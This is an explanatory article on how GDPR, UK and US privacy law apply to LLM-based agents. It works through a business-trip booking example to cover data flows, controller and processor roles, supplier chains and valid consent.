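# Privacy, consent and legal responsibility when LLM-based software acts for people

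## What happens to personal data when LLM software acts?

An AI agent is software in which a large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, plans steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools. People and organisations use agents to answer mail, search files, fill in forms, buy goods and prepare decisions. Nearly all of that work involves information about people, often including many who have never heard of the agent, such as those in a user's mailbox or a company's customer database. Privacy law in the EU and the UK applies to an organisation's handling of such information whether a person or a program does it. Legislators wrote most of that law before agents existed, and the British and Spanish regulators both published long papers in early 2026 on how it applies to agents.

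### How an agent works

A chatbot takes a question and returns text. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in LLM agents, describes how older chatbots kept no state after an exchange, accessed no outside data and took no action in the world. The main privacy worry was that a model would repeat something it had memorised from its training data.

An agent puts the same kind of model inside a loop. A user or a schedule supplies a goal, and a surrounding program passes it to the model along with a list of available tools. The model produces either an answer or a tool call, which is a short structured request to another program or service, such as a search of a calendar between two dates. The surrounding program carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model receives next. This repeats until the task is complete or a limit stops it.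 The model has access to the calendar only through this text, so whatever the calendar returns must be sent to wherever the model runs, which is often another company's servers.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), defines agents as language models and similar systems "scaffolded" with databases, memory, operating systems and other ways of interacting with the world, as quoted in Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI* (2026), a legal blog post. Ordinary automation also connects programs to one another. But traditional software typically follows a fixed route to a result, while an agent works out its route as it goes, according to Lewis Silkin's *ICO tech futures report* (2026), a law firm's summary of the ICO's paper.

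A language model on its own keeps nothing from one request to the next, so an agent's memory is a separate component. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, distinguishes the memory an agent works with from the logs that record what it did. Working memory may last for a single task or persist for months. Persistent memory can hold facts about the user, records of how earlier tasks went, and rules the agent has refined for itself. Storing this information does not retrain the model, though people sometimes call it learning. Logs let an organisation trace errors and attacks, but they also accumulate personal data. Where one model serves several parts of a business, its logs can contain the prompts and results from all of them.

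How much of this processing a person sees depends on the software's design. The AEPD lists four arrangements: the agent proposes and a human operates, the two work together, the agent operates with human approval, or the agent operates and a human only observes. Lahjouji and Colaco argue that as an agent becomes more autonomous, more data stores need protection and the user can observe a smaller share of them. A company could enforce privacy in a chatbot at one point, by filtering its answers, but an agent can also leak information through the queries it writes, the results it retrieves, the details it passes to tools, its messages to other agents and its memory.

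### A business trip, step by step

The AEPD illustrates all this with an example that is dull on purpose. An agent detects a trip in an employee's calendar. It contacts accommodation services, checks the exchange rate, the transport routes and the weather forecast, looks at the news, and makes a selection. Then it goes back to the services, buys what the trip requires and sends the employee the plan and the documents. The agency lists these tasks without itemising the data. For an ordinary trip, with a language model that an outside company runs, the flows would look roughly like this:

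| Step | Whose data the agent reads | Where the data goes | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects the trip | The employee's; also that of clients or colleagues in the calendar entry | The company running the language model | The entry, in working memory and in the model company's logs |
| Searches for hotels | The employee's dates, destination and preferences | Hotels and booking sites | Search records at each site; offers in the agent's memory |
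| Checks currency, routes, weather and news | Often nobody's, beyond a place and a date | Four or more information services | Queries in their logs, perhaps with an account or device identifier |
| Makes a selection | The employee's, including past trips if memory holds them | The language model again | The comparison, and any preference the model has inferred |
| Buys tickets and a room | The employee's name, identity details, loyalty numbers and payment card | Carriers, hotels and payment companies | Bookings, receipts, possibly stored login details |
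| Sends the itinerary | The employee's; also that of any travelling companions | The mail provider and every recipient | The sent message, and a record of the trip for next time |

The employee sees the last row. The AEPD describes an agent's calls to internet services as partial outputs that leave the organisation, are not meant for the user, and may contain personal data without the user or the organisation noticing. This can happen without an attack or malfunction, because the agent has to send a request to search for a hotel, and the model writes that request. A search for a room in Lyon for two nights in March reveals little. But suppose the agent's memory includes the employee's need for a wheelchair-accessible room, and the model adds this to every search because it improves the results. Five booking sites then hold information about her health, although she will use only one of them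 to book a room.

The weather query may well be harmless by comparison. In the AEPD's analysis, a service that receives no personal information and cannot link the request to a user has no role under data protection law. But the request can easily become linkable. If the same identifier accompanies the weather, currency and hotel queries, anyone who holds all three can work out where the employee will be and when.

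The AEPD warns against letting the word "agent" create a "technological fog". An agent that books travel for an employee uses the same data and contacts the same services as an office assistant or an outside travel agency would, so the legal analysis of purpose, necessity and justification begins in the same place. An agent might even reduce the flow of data, since booking sites cannot profile the browsing behaviour of an employee who never visits them. But an agent can also send a copy of a calendar entry to a software company and keep a verbatim record of every option it considered, which a human assistant would not do. The AEPD accepts that there is a difference, and tells organisations to take into account any additional processing that the agent's digital components cause.

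### The basic law

The main European statute is *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), better known as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The UK kept it after leaving the EU and now amends its own version, the UK GDPR.

The GDPR covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, whom the law calls the data subject. The information need not be secret or intimate. A work email address counts, and so does a loyalty number if someone can connect it to its holder. The law applies to "processing", which includes collecting, consulting, storing, sharing and deleting data, so an agent that only reads a calendar entry is already processing the data of everyone in it. Some of those people will be non-users, who have no dealings with the agent. The *Statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence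 tools and AI model training* (2026), from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, notes that people who write to someone with an agent on their mailbox are unlikely to know about it. The definition of personal data has been debated in negotiations to amend the GDPR. EU member states agreed in October 2026 on a position that would keep the definition as it is, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), but the European Parliament had not yet settled its own position.

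An organization's duties under the GDPR depend on its role. The controller decides why and how to process the data, and has the main obligations. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf and on its instructions. In the travel example, the employer is the controller. In the AEPD's view, a travel agency that the employer hires to make the arrangements would be a processor. The agent is neither, because it is only a means that the controller has chosen. However, a long chain of suppliers behind the agent can make the roles hard to assign.

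A controller needs a lawful basis for each purpose, and the GDPR offers six:

- the data subject has consented, which requires a free, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of her wishes;
- the processing is necessary for a contract with her, or for steps she has requested before entering one;
- a legal obligation requires it;
- it is necessary to protect someone's vital interests, typically their life;
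- it is necessary for a task in the public interest or for the exercise of official authority;
- it is necessary for the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party, and the data subject's interests and rights do not override them.

(The UK has added a basis for a list of "recognised" legitimate interests, such as preventing crime.) For the business trip, the employment contract or the employer's legitimate interests fit better than consent, since an employee can seldom refuse an employer freely. The client in the calendar entry has no employment contract with the company, so legitimate interests are the most likely basis for processing her data. In the AEPD's view, replacing an assistant with an agent does not require a new basis if the processing stays the same, but any processing that the agent adds does need one.

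The GDPR prohibits processing special category data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, and the controller also needs a lawful basis. The term covers data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs and trade union membership, together with genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. An agent can trigger this prohibition without anyone intending it. A request for a wheelchair-accessible room, for example, is both a travel preference and a fact about health. The ICO counts the unintended use or inference of special category data among the new risks of agents.

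Even with a lawful basis, the controller must follow general principles, several of which are hard to reconcile with software that chooses its own steps. One is purpose limitation, which requires the controller to collect data for specified purposes and not reuse it in ways incompatible with them. An agent is most useful when its task is open-ended, and the ICO expects that organisations will be tempted to define purposes too broadly to allow for this. Memory makes compliance harder still, because a detail the agent saved to book a trip remains available for unrelated tasks.

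Data minimisation limits processing to what the purpose requires. The AEPD gives the example of an agent that must check whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. The agent could download and search the list, which would process every guest's data, or it could ask the organiser a yes-or-no question. Both methods give the same answer, and the agent's choice between them depends on its design and instructions. A human assistant would need the same guidance.

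Transparency requires the controller to tell people, among other things, why it processes their data, who receives it and how long it will keep it. If the travel agent sends calendar entries to an outside model company, the controller must disclose this in the privacy notice. Listing recipients is much harder when the agent picks websites during the task than when a developer has fixed the tools in advance. Accountability requires the controller to comply and be able to demonstrate it. For agents, the AEPD takes this to mean designing and documenting the data flows, and identifying the third parties behind each system and their legal roles. For the travel agent, the controller would have to fill in the table above with the actual details before the first trip. The GDPR also has principles on fairness, accuracy, retention and security.

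### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy act. Federal laws cover particular sectors, including health data held by hospitals, insurers and their contractors, data held by financial institutions, and data that online services collect from young children. Because coverage depends more on who holds the data than on what the data is, a medical record can lose its federal health-privacy protection when a patient passes it to an agent she has chosen herself. Around twenty states have broader statutes, beginning with the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018. Most of these let residents see their data, delete it or opt out of its sale. Most also let a business use ordinary personal data once it has given notice, whereas the GDPR requires a lawful basis before any use begins. Many do require consent for sensitive data. Most state statutes exclude people acting as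 employees, with California's the main exception, so the traveller in the Spanish example would have few rights under the other states' statutes. Consumer protection law fills some of the gaps by letting the Federal Trade Commission act against unfair or deceptive practices, which include breaking a published privacy promise. State attorneys general have similar powers.

### Permission and responsibility

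Whether an agent was permitted to use personal data is a separate question from whether it was permitted to take an action. The first is mostly a matter for privacy law, while contract law, consumer law and the rules on access to computer systems all bear on the second. For example, an employer may have a lawful basis for everything its agent reads, yet the agent may buy a non-refundable ticket that nobody wanted. The agent might also accept a website's terms while making the purchase. The AEPD warns that agents could give consents or enter into contracts on a user's behalf, by mistake or because of an attack such as prompt injection, in which text on a web page steers the agent. Conversely, everyone may have wanted the ticket, but the agent read a colleague's medical appointment while looking for free dates.

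A third question is who is responsible for each, and the answers may differ. The ICO holds that organisations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of the agents they develop, deploy or build into their systems. That does little to establish who pays for the ticket, because the employer, the agent's developer, the company running the model and the airline may each have a contract that puts the cost on somebody else.

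## Who is responsible for the data under privacy law?

Because an agent is only a means of processing, the organisation that uses it is normally responsible for the data. Inside Privacy's *Spanish supervisory authority issues detailed guidance on agentic AI and GDPR compliance*, a legal blog post, summarises the Spanish regulator's view that software's autonomy, however great, does not move legal responsibility from one organisation to another. The UK regulator, the ICO, takes the same position in *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of its January 2026 Tech Futures report. It writes that agents "are not and should not be considered as legal entities", even if companies try to blame them for errors. The ICO accepts that developers and deployers lack full control over how an agent behaves, but they still decide whether to use it and how much risk to tolerate.

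Responsibility is harder to assign when several organisations handle the same data. The main authority on this is *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection regulators. In the EDPB's view, roles depend on what each party actually does, so a company that decides why and how to process data is a controller even if its contract calls it a processor.

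The controller always decides the purpose of processing, but a processor may decide practical details of the method. The EDPB reserves the "essential means" to the controller: which data to process, whose data, for how long, and who may have access. For example, an employer that outsources its payroll tells the payroll company whom to pay, how much, and how long to keep the records, but the payroll company can choose its own software and remain a processor.

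An agent complicates this division because it makes some of the reserved decisions while it runs. For example, nobody at the employer chooses the particular booking site to which the agent sends an employee's travel dates. If a supplier built the agent, one could argue that the supplier's design helped to determine who received the data. The EDPB's rule for standardised services predates agents but fits them fairly well. Under that rule, the controller must receive a detailed description of the service and actively approve how it handles data, and the processor may not later change the essential elements without approval. An employer that approves a travel agent limited to ten named booking sites has therefore decided who may receive the data. If the employer instead approves whatever sites the agent chooses, it has decided very little and would struggle to show a regulator otherwise.

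### How the Spanish agency assigns roles

The AEPD works through the roles service by service. Its starting point is again the comparison with a human assistant.

The simplest arrangement is an agent that runs entirely on the employer's own machines, including the language model, and contacts nobody outside. The employer is then the controller, and there is no other role to assign. Part of the business trip could work this way, since software can detect a trip in a calendar locally, but booking a room requires contact with an outside party.

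A weather or currency service stays outside data protection law only if the agent strips out identifiers, cookies and any user history, so that the service receives no personal data. If the service links queries to a user to function, for example by saving the context of earlier exchanges, the AEPD treats it as a processor, even though the content of each query is impersonal.

A service that receives personal data to carry out part of the task is also a processor. One example is the company running the language model, which receives the calendar entry and returns a plan. Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection guidance from the Spanish AEPD*, a law firm's summary, says only that such a service will "typically" be a processor.

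Other recipients are controllers because they use the data for their own activities. The AEPD gives the example of a clinic whose agent automatically sends treatment expenses to a patient's insurer. The insurer needs the information for its own contract with the patient, so one controller is passing data to another, just as it would if a clerk sent the file. The EDPB treats a travel agency, an airline and a hotel as three separate controllers when the agency passes on customers' details to make reservations. It also treats a bank that pays salaries for an employer as a controller, because the bank decides which data it needs and how long to keep it. A company that processes the card payment for a hotel room is probably a controller for similar reasons.

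In one example in the AEPD's guide, an agent retrieves an employee's billing information from a car-hire agency that the employer has engaged. The English translation describes this as a relationship between two controllers, but the Spanish original describes it as one between a controller and a processor. The Spanish must be the intended version, since the sentence begins with "however" and contrasts the agency with public registers, which are controllers. The agency's classification as a processor is still open to argument, because a car-hire company also needs drivers' details for its own contracts and insurance, much as a hotel does.

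Finally, an employer may buy the whole agent as a service. The AEPD regards the supplier as a processor, by analogy with an outside travel agency that arranges staff trips. Travel companies have contested that analogy. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, addressed one such dispute in a 2020 letter, *Relationship with travel agency*. A contractor that booked staff travel for an institution insisted that it was a separate controller, citing the example of the agency, the airline and the hotel. The EDPS replied that in that example the customers deal directly with the agency, whereas staff reach the contractor through an employer that could have done the work in-house. It concluded that the contractor would not have processed the data if the client had not requested it. The contractor set its own retention periods, but the institution could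 adopt them as its own through the contract, provided it knew what they were.

The letter applied a separate regulation for EU institutions, but its definition of a processor is almost identical to the GDPR's. Despite the letter, Corporate Traveller (2022), a business travel company, still describes itself as a controller, partly because it sets retention periods to suit its legal obligations and its interests as a listed company. This argument is somewhat better than the contractor's because it refers to purposes other than the client's. An agent supplier could make the same argument, so an employer should not assume that the AEPD's analogy settles the question.

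Applied to the business trip, the analysis gives these results:

| Part of the trip | Outside organisation | Likely role | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finds the trip using a model on the employer's machines | None | None to assign | The employer is the only organisation involved |
| Weather and currency queries without identifiers | Information service | None | It cannot link the query to anyone |
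| The same queries, with a saved user history | Information service | Processor | It links queries to the employee to provide the service |
| An outside model reads the calendar entry | Model company | Processor | It handles the entry for the employer's task |
| Booking and payment | Hotel, airline, payment company | Separate controllers | Each needs the data for its own business |
| The employer buys the complete agent | Agent supplier | Processor, subject to dispute | It arranges trips on the employer's behalf |

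The weather service appears twice in the table because its role depends on how the agent is built. This illustrates one of the ICO's key findings, that the design and architecture of an agentic system affect how data protection law applies to it and how people exercise their rights. The choice of data and tools matters, as do the controls on them. For example, an employer might configure its agent to ask before opening personal files or to get approval for purchases above a set amount.

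The ICO lists the difficulty of settling roles along the supply chain as a new risk of agents, but its chapter on risks does not assign roles to particular services, whereas the AEPD does. The ICO's report also has limited legal weight because, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*, the ICO says it is neither guidance nor a set of formal regulatory expectations.

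### Contracts and impact assessments

Once an employer has identified its processors, Article 28 of the GDPR determines what it must agree with them. It may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of compliance, and it needs a binding written contract with each. Under that contract the processor must:

- process the data only on the controller's documented instructions;
- bind the people who handle the data to confidentiality;
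- take appropriate security measures;
- obtain the controller's authorisation before engaging another processor;
- help the controller respond when people exercise their rights;
- help it with security, breach notification and impact assessments;
- delete or return the data when the service ends, as the controller chooses;
- provide the information needed to demonstrate compliance, and allow audits.

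The EDPB expects a contract to do more than repeat the regulation. For software that books travel, the contract could usefully specify how long the model company keeps prompts, and whether "delete" covers the agent's memory as well as the original bookings. If the software has inferred that an employee prefers ground-floor rooms, that inference should be deleted too. The AEPD adds that people must be able to exercise their rights over data in both the memory and the logs. An employee may be entitled to copies of the instructions she typed into the agent, because these can be personal data about her.

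An instruction to "book the trip" leaves many details unspecified. That does not by itself breach the contract, since the EDPB lets a processor use some discretion about how best to serve the controller's interests. The contract therefore has to set the limits of that discretion, including which categories of data the agent may use and who may receive them.

Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any processing likely to create a high risk for people, especially where it uses new technology. The controller describes the processing, examines whether it is necessary and proportionate, identifies the risks and sets out measures to reduce them. The article lists some cases that always require an assessment, such as the large-scale use of special category data. If the risk would remain high despite the measures, the controller must consult the regulator before starting.

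The ICO applies this ordinary test to agents, so using one does not automatically trigger an assessment. The AEPD expects organisations to repeat their risk management whenever they add an agent to existing processing, because the agent changes at least the nature of that processing. An agent that books travel, sees only trip requests and uses a fixed list of suppliers might fall below the threshold for a full assessment, but one with standing access to every employee's mailbox probably would not. The agent's supplier must help with the assessment, but the employer is responsible for carrying it out. The supplier's standard document cannot explain why a particular employer needs the agent to read its mail.

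### When the supplier has its own purposes

A supplier that uses the data for its own purposes is no longer only a processor. It becomes a controller for that use and needs its own lawful basis. The AEPD gives retraining models and security work as examples, and accepts that such reuse may be lawful. If the supplier acted against the customer's instructions, it has also infringed the GDPR and, according to the EDPB, may face sanctions.

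If the contract does permit the reuse, the employer is disclosing its employees' and clients' data for a purpose unrelated to the trip, and it must be able to justify that disclosure. It also loses some control over the data. The EDPS points out that the law itself restricts what a processor may do with data, whereas limits on a separate controller's further use have to be negotiated and are harder to enforce. The travel contractor in the EDPS letter wanted to be a controller while leaving its client to find the lawful basis, which the EDPS said a controller cannot do. Reuse is a current issue for agents. In late 2026, several companies that had planned to train models on users' private messages promised Ireland's Data Protection Commission that they would not.

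A supplier and customer who decide on the processing together are joint controllers. Separate decisions are enough if they complement each other and the processing could not happen without both. The EU's Court of Justice applied this reasoning to Fashion ID, an online shop that had embedded Facebook's "Like" button. The shop and Facebook jointly controlled the collection of visitors' data and its transmission to Facebook, but the shop was not responsible for what Facebook did with the data afterwards.

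The EDPB infers from that case that choosing another company's tool for one's own purposes will likely amount to a joint decision about means. This alone does not make every agent supplier a joint controller with its customers, because joint control also requires joint participation in deciding the purposes. A supplier that only earns a fee has no purpose of its own for the data, so it remains a processor.

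A recruitment example in the guidelines is closer to some agent products. A recruiter searches for candidates among both the CVs its client has received and those in its own database. Combining the two improves the recruiter's matching service and increases its revenue. The EDPB considers the two companies joint controllers for the search, although each is the sole controller for its other work. Suppose the supplier of an LLM-based travel agent pools trip data from all the employers it serves to improve its recommendations to each of them. By the same reasoning, the supplier and an employer could be joint controllers for the pooled recommendations, even if they describe the supplier as a processor in their contract.

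Joint controllers must agree who will do what, particularly who informs people and who answers their requests. Their responsibilities need not be equal. Whatever they agree, an employee can exercise her rights against either company.

### Chains of suppliers

The supplier of an agent rarely runs everything itself. It may rent a language model from one company and servers from another. If these companies handle the employer's data on its behalf, they are sub-processors. The employer must authorise each one individually or give a general authorisation, in which case the supplier must notify it of changes and give it a chance to object. The supplier must impose the same data protection obligations on its sub-processors, and it remains fully liable to the employer if they fail to meet those obligations.

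Companies already use this system for cloud services, where the list of sub-processors changes a few times a year. An agent can change who receives the data within minutes. *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR*, a commentary by the law firm Freshfields, gives the example of an agent told to reschedule all client meetings affected by a new travel policy. That instruction could lead the agent to access calendars, search several systems and message clients, with no human decision at any step. If the agent also finds an online translation tool and pastes a client's message into it, the employer may have taken on a processor without an adequate contract, since nobody has checked whether the tool's standard terms meet Article 28.

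The AEPD makes the controller responsible for preventing this. An employer that builds its own agent should determine which services the agent can reach, review those services' terms and look for alternatives where necessary. An employer that buys a complete agent has the same duties and must also examine the chain of sub-processors. Where the consequences for people could be serious, the AEPD expects evidence beyond the formal paperwork, such as tests of the service or a review of incidents that other customers have reported.

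Companies in a chain do not all belong under the same contract. The EDPB recognises successive controllers, such as the airline on a business trip, each with its own purpose and means for its part of the work. But it also warns against dividing the chain into steps so small that a shared purpose is hidden. An agent supplier and a booking platform that jointly designed a service to sell trips could be joint controllers of that service, even if each step looks independent on its own.

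### Private users

The GDPR usually does not cover a person who uses an agent on her own mailbox, because it exempts an individual's "purely personal or household activity". Its preamble gives correspondence and keeping addresses as examples. The UK has the same exemption. Asking an agent to sort family messages or plan a holiday with friends would ordinarily qualify, even though the agent reads other people's data.

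The Court of Justice has interpreted the exemption narrowly. It refused to apply it to a Swedish church volunteer who had published information about her colleagues on a website open to anyone (*Lindqvist*, 2003), or to a homeowner whose security camera also recorded the public street (*Ryneš*, 2014). In 2018, it held that the exemption did not cover Jehovah's Witnesses who took notes about the people they visited, because their preaching reached beyond the private sphere. The same limits should apply to agents. If the holiday planner also manages the user's freelance clients, the exemption does not cover that work, and it would not cover an agent that published her friends' travel plans on an open web page.

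The supplier of a personal agent does not share its customer's exemption. The GDPR's preamble states that the regulation applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for personal activities. It can be less clear whether a supplier is a controller or a processor. It is a controller for anything it does for its own purposes, such as product development. It might argue that it is only a processor for the assistance itself, because it follows the user's instructions. Yet the supplier often decides how long memory lasts, which information the agent collects and where that information goes, and the EDPB counts such decisions among the essential means of processing. This makes a good case for treating many suppliers as controllers for at least part of the service. The AEPD's guide does not settle the question, because it excludes domestic use from its scope, though it warns that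 the law may still have implications there.

The ICO expects suppliers to apply good governance before they sell an agent and to make sure it suits the customer's tasks. It reasons that most users will get a personal assistant from a company because they cannot build one, and that members of the public are also unlikely to have the skills to govern it. Such an assistant may need access to calendars, accounts and information about the people its user deals with.

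### The nearest US roles

Many US state privacy statutes use the terms "controller" and "processor", but California uses "business" and "service provider". A business may pass personal information to a service provider, which handles it on the business's behalf under a written contract. The contract must prohibit the provider from selling the information or using it outside the specified services, and must restrict combining it with data from other sources. Without a suitable contract, the recipient is not a service provider, and the transfer may count as a sale that residents can opt out of. California's regulations let a service provider use the information internally to improve its services, within limits, so an agent supplier may have more room to reuse data there than as a processor under the GDPR.

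Under the federal Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), a company that handles protected health information on behalf of a hospital, an insurer or another organisation covered by the act is a "business associate". If a hospital used an agent to arrange patients' transport, it would need a business associate agreement with the agent's supplier, and the supplier would need one with any model company that received the patients' details. Federal regulators can act directly against either company. HIPAA does not protect an employee's request for a wheelchair-accessible room, because it does not cover records that an employer holds in its role as employer.

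### Can a controller do all this?

Critics doubt that a deployer can perform a controller's duties when much larger companies design the service and write the contract. This concern predates agents. In *Comments on EDPB Guidelines 07/2020*, McAuley, Edwards and colleagues (2020) asked the EDPB to clarify how technology providers influence the purposes and means of processing, especially where power is clearly imbalanced. *Spotlight on agentic AI*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, argues that deciding who is the controller purely on the facts may be too blunt for agents. The developer is often best placed to protect people because it can change the product for everyone, but the GDPR regulates data processing rather than the making of tools. Minssen's *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law* raises the broader possibility that agents and privacy law are fundamentally mismatched.

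Regulators respond that weak bargaining power does not change a company's role. The EDPB gives the example of a cloud storage provider that offers every customer the same take-it-or-leave-it terms. The customer is still the controller, because it chose to use that provider for its own purposes. *EDPB Guidelines 07/2020*, a note on the consultation draft by the law firm Elvinger Hoss, reports that an imbalance of power cannot justify accepting terms that breach the GDPR. A customer that cannot get lawful terms must go elsewhere or do without the service.

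The ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* acknowledges that responsibility can be difficult to allocate in complex AI supply chains. But regulators have not moved towards a fixed rule. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation text on collecting training data, still calls for a case-by-case analysis of who is a controller.

The reply is sound on who is responsible. If a company could shed its duties by signing a one-sided contract, people would lose protection where the chain of companies using their data is longest. The reply is less convincing on what a small employer can do. Such an employer will not audit a large model company, and its real choices are which supplier to use, which tools to enable and whether to use an agent at all. Those choices can amount to proper control over an agent with a short, fixed list of services,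 but not over one that picks recipients from the open web, because nobody can review a contract with a company the agent has yet to find.

Bristows suggests treating developers, deployers and intermediaries as joint controllers, so that each bears some responsibility. This would help an employee who wants to pursue the company that designed the agent. But under the EDPB's test, a developer that only provides a paid service is not a joint controller, because it has no purpose of its own for processing the data. To make such a developer responsible, courts would have to broaden the test, or legislators would have to place duties on developers directly.

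The AEPD sees agents as a partial remedy, since an agent could monitor changes to suppliers' terms and check that suppliers follow them. That might make a long chain of suppliers easier to supervise, but it would still depend on suppliers disclosing what they do with the data.

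## What counts as consent when an agent is involved?

People use the word "consent" for three different acts. A person can agree to an organisation's use of her personal data, which is what the GDPR means by the word. She can give a program technical access to one of her accounts. Or she can tell an agent to do something. Software often combines these in one click, which usually settles only the access, though it is easy to assume that it settles all three.

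### One click on a calendar

Suppose the employee in the Spanish regulator's travel example connects the agent to her calendar herself. The calendar company shows her a page listing the permissions the agent needs, such as reading and editing every event, and she clicks "Allow". The company then issues a token, a string of characters that works like a key, and the agent attaches it to each tool call. The company's server checks that the token is valid and covers that type of request, but not why the agent is making it. With the same token, the agent can look up the dates of a trip to Lyon or read two years of medical appointments.

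The employee's click is poor evidence of consent. Consent has to be for a purpose, but the permission page describes operations on a calendar. It rarely names the company that runs the language model or gives a retention period for the agent's memory. If the employer expects all staff to use the agent, the employee has no free choice. She also cannot consent for the client in the calendar entry. The employer can normally rely on another lawful basis, as it would for any business trip. The problem arises when a company has no other basis and relies on the click.

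The click is also not an instruction to the agent. Permission to edit events lets the agent move a meeting, but nobody has asked it to. If the employee later types "book me a room in Lyon", she is giving an instruction, which may require access she has not yet granted. Contract law determines whether the resulting purchase binds her.

Some agents bypass the permission page. The AEPD points out that an agent that controls the cursor and views the screen can reach the same data and perform the same actions as the user. It can access every account she is logged in to, and no company has shown her a list of what that access includes.

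### The conditions for valid consent

Article 4(11) of the GDPR defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Article 7 requires the controller to be able to prove the consent, to word the request plainly and keep it separate from other matters, and to let the person withdraw consent at any time.

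These conditions are hard to meet with an open-ended instruction. For example, a private customer might tell her agent, "Look after my travel from now on," and the agent's supplier might want to treat that as consent to everything the agent then does with her data. The GDPR exempts her own household use, but it does not exempt the supplier.

A user's consent may not be free even if she chose to buy the product. Under Article 7(4) of the GDPR, it depends partly on whether the supplier has made the service conditional on consent to processing that the service does not need. A supplier that refuses to book trips unless she lets it train models on her messages would probably fail that test. Employers still have the problem that staff can seldom refuse freely, which the EDPB's 2020 guidelines on consent treat as the normal case. They could reduce this problem by offering an ordinary booking website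 as a real alternative.

Consent must also be specific, which in the GDPR means specific to a purpose. The customer does not have to approve every search. "Arranging the trips you ask for" could be one purpose that covers many steps, so an open-ended instruction could still be specific enough. But that purpose would not cover improving the supplier's product or building a profile of her spending. Each of those needs its own request, and she must be able to accept one and refuse another.

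The requirement that consent be informed is harder to meet, because the agent makes some of the relevant choices after the user has agreed. According to the EDPB, a person must at least know who the controller is, the purpose of each operation, the types of data involved and her right to withdraw consent. Any other controllers that intend to rely on the same consent should be named. A supplier can meet this standard if the agent has a fixed list of partners, but it cannot name in advance a booking site that the agent will only find next month.

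Typing an instruction is an affirmative action, but it may not show what the user has agreed to let happen to her data. A customer who asks an agent to arrange her travel has not obviously agreed to have her calendar copied to a model company. In *Planet49* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that a pre-ticked box was not valid consent to cookies, because a user who leaves the tick in place may never have read the text beside it. The same problem arises when an agent announces a plan and proceeds after ten seconds of silence, because the user may not have read the plan.

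The supplier's logs would help prove what she typed, but the supplier also needs a record of what it told her beforehand. If that information was in paragraph 34 of its terms and conditions, Article 7(2) is another obstacle, because it requires the supplier to make a request for consent clearly distinguishable from other matters.

### Withdrawal

Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. If the customer agreed by typing a sentence in a chat window, she should be able to withdraw in the same window. Processing done before the withdrawal remains lawful, but the supplier then has to stop any processing that relied on her consent and delete the data unless it has another basis for keeping it.

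Disconnecting the calendar cancels the token, which only stops the agent from reading new entries. Old entries may survive in the agent's memory, the model company's logs and any summaries the agent has written for itself. A supplier that relies on consent therefore has to know which stored facts came from which permission, which is difficult if the agent's memory is one large text file. Hotels will also keep the user's bookings, which they need for their own contracts and accounts.

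The AEPD suggests that controllers consider letting people change their choices, revoke consent or restrict particular services at any time. People could choose separately for each category of data, type of processing and recipient, and list what they always allow and never allow. For the travel customer, this could mean "share my dates with any hotel, my passport number only with the airline, and my health information with nobody unless you ask me". A program can check such rules before it sends anything, and she can withdraw a specific permission.

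### Explicit consent

For special category data, the consent exception in Article 9 of the GDPR requires explicit consent to one or more specified purposes. The GDPR does not define "explicit", but the EDPB takes it to require an express statement, such as a signed declaration or a completed electronic form. Agreement that the controller infers from an action is not enough.

Suppose the customer asks for a wheelchair-accessible room. Her request describes a room and does not mention the model company or the five booking sites that might receive this health information, although one could argue that it contains her agreement to pass the information on. A careful supplier would have the agent stop and ask whether it may tell three named hotels that she uses a wheelchair. If she says yes, which takes a few seconds, her consent is explicit, specific and informed.

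An employer could rarely rely on explicit consent for the same room, because employees may not be free to refuse. It might instead rely on the exception for employment-law obligations, which in many countries include adjustments for disabled staff. That exception covers only what is needed to meet the obligation.

### When another basis fits better

Much of what an agent does for its user needs no consent, because a company may process the data it needs to perform its contract with her. If she pays a company to arrange her travel, for example, it needs her dates and destination. The Court of Justice held in its 2023 judgment on Meta's personalised advertising that the processing must be objectively indispensable to the main purpose of the contract. It is not enough that the contract mentions the processing or that the company finds it useful. Reading the calendar entry for her trip could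 pass that test, but keeping her entire calendar in case a pattern emerges probably would not. A contract with the user also cannot justify processing data about other people in her calendar, and it is not one of the Article 9 exceptions that permit processing sensitive data.

Asking for consent anyway, as a precaution, can backfire on a company. A customer who has clicked "I consent" will reasonably believe that withdrawing her consent will stop the processing. The EDPB also does not allow a controller to switch to another legal basis when the consent turns out to be invalid. The controller must choose the basis before it collects the data and tell people which one it chose.

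It is usually sensible for an agent's supplier to rely on the contract for the core task and request consent for optional or sensitive uses. This also means users are asked fewer questions.

### How often should an agent ask?

Developers can have an agent seek permission in three broad ways: once at the start for a wide range of actions, before every action, or only before actions that seem risky. Asking once is convenient, but the user must decide when she knows least about what the agent will do. Asking every time gives her the most information and the most opportunities to refuse, but also the most reason to stop reading the requests.

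Felt and colleagues observed this with phones in *Android Permissions* (2012), for which they surveyed 308 Android users online and watched another 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permission screen when they installed an app. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions mean. The EDPB's consent guidelines describe a similar "click fatigue" online, in which frequent requests stop working as warnings, and make controllers responsible for finding a remedy.

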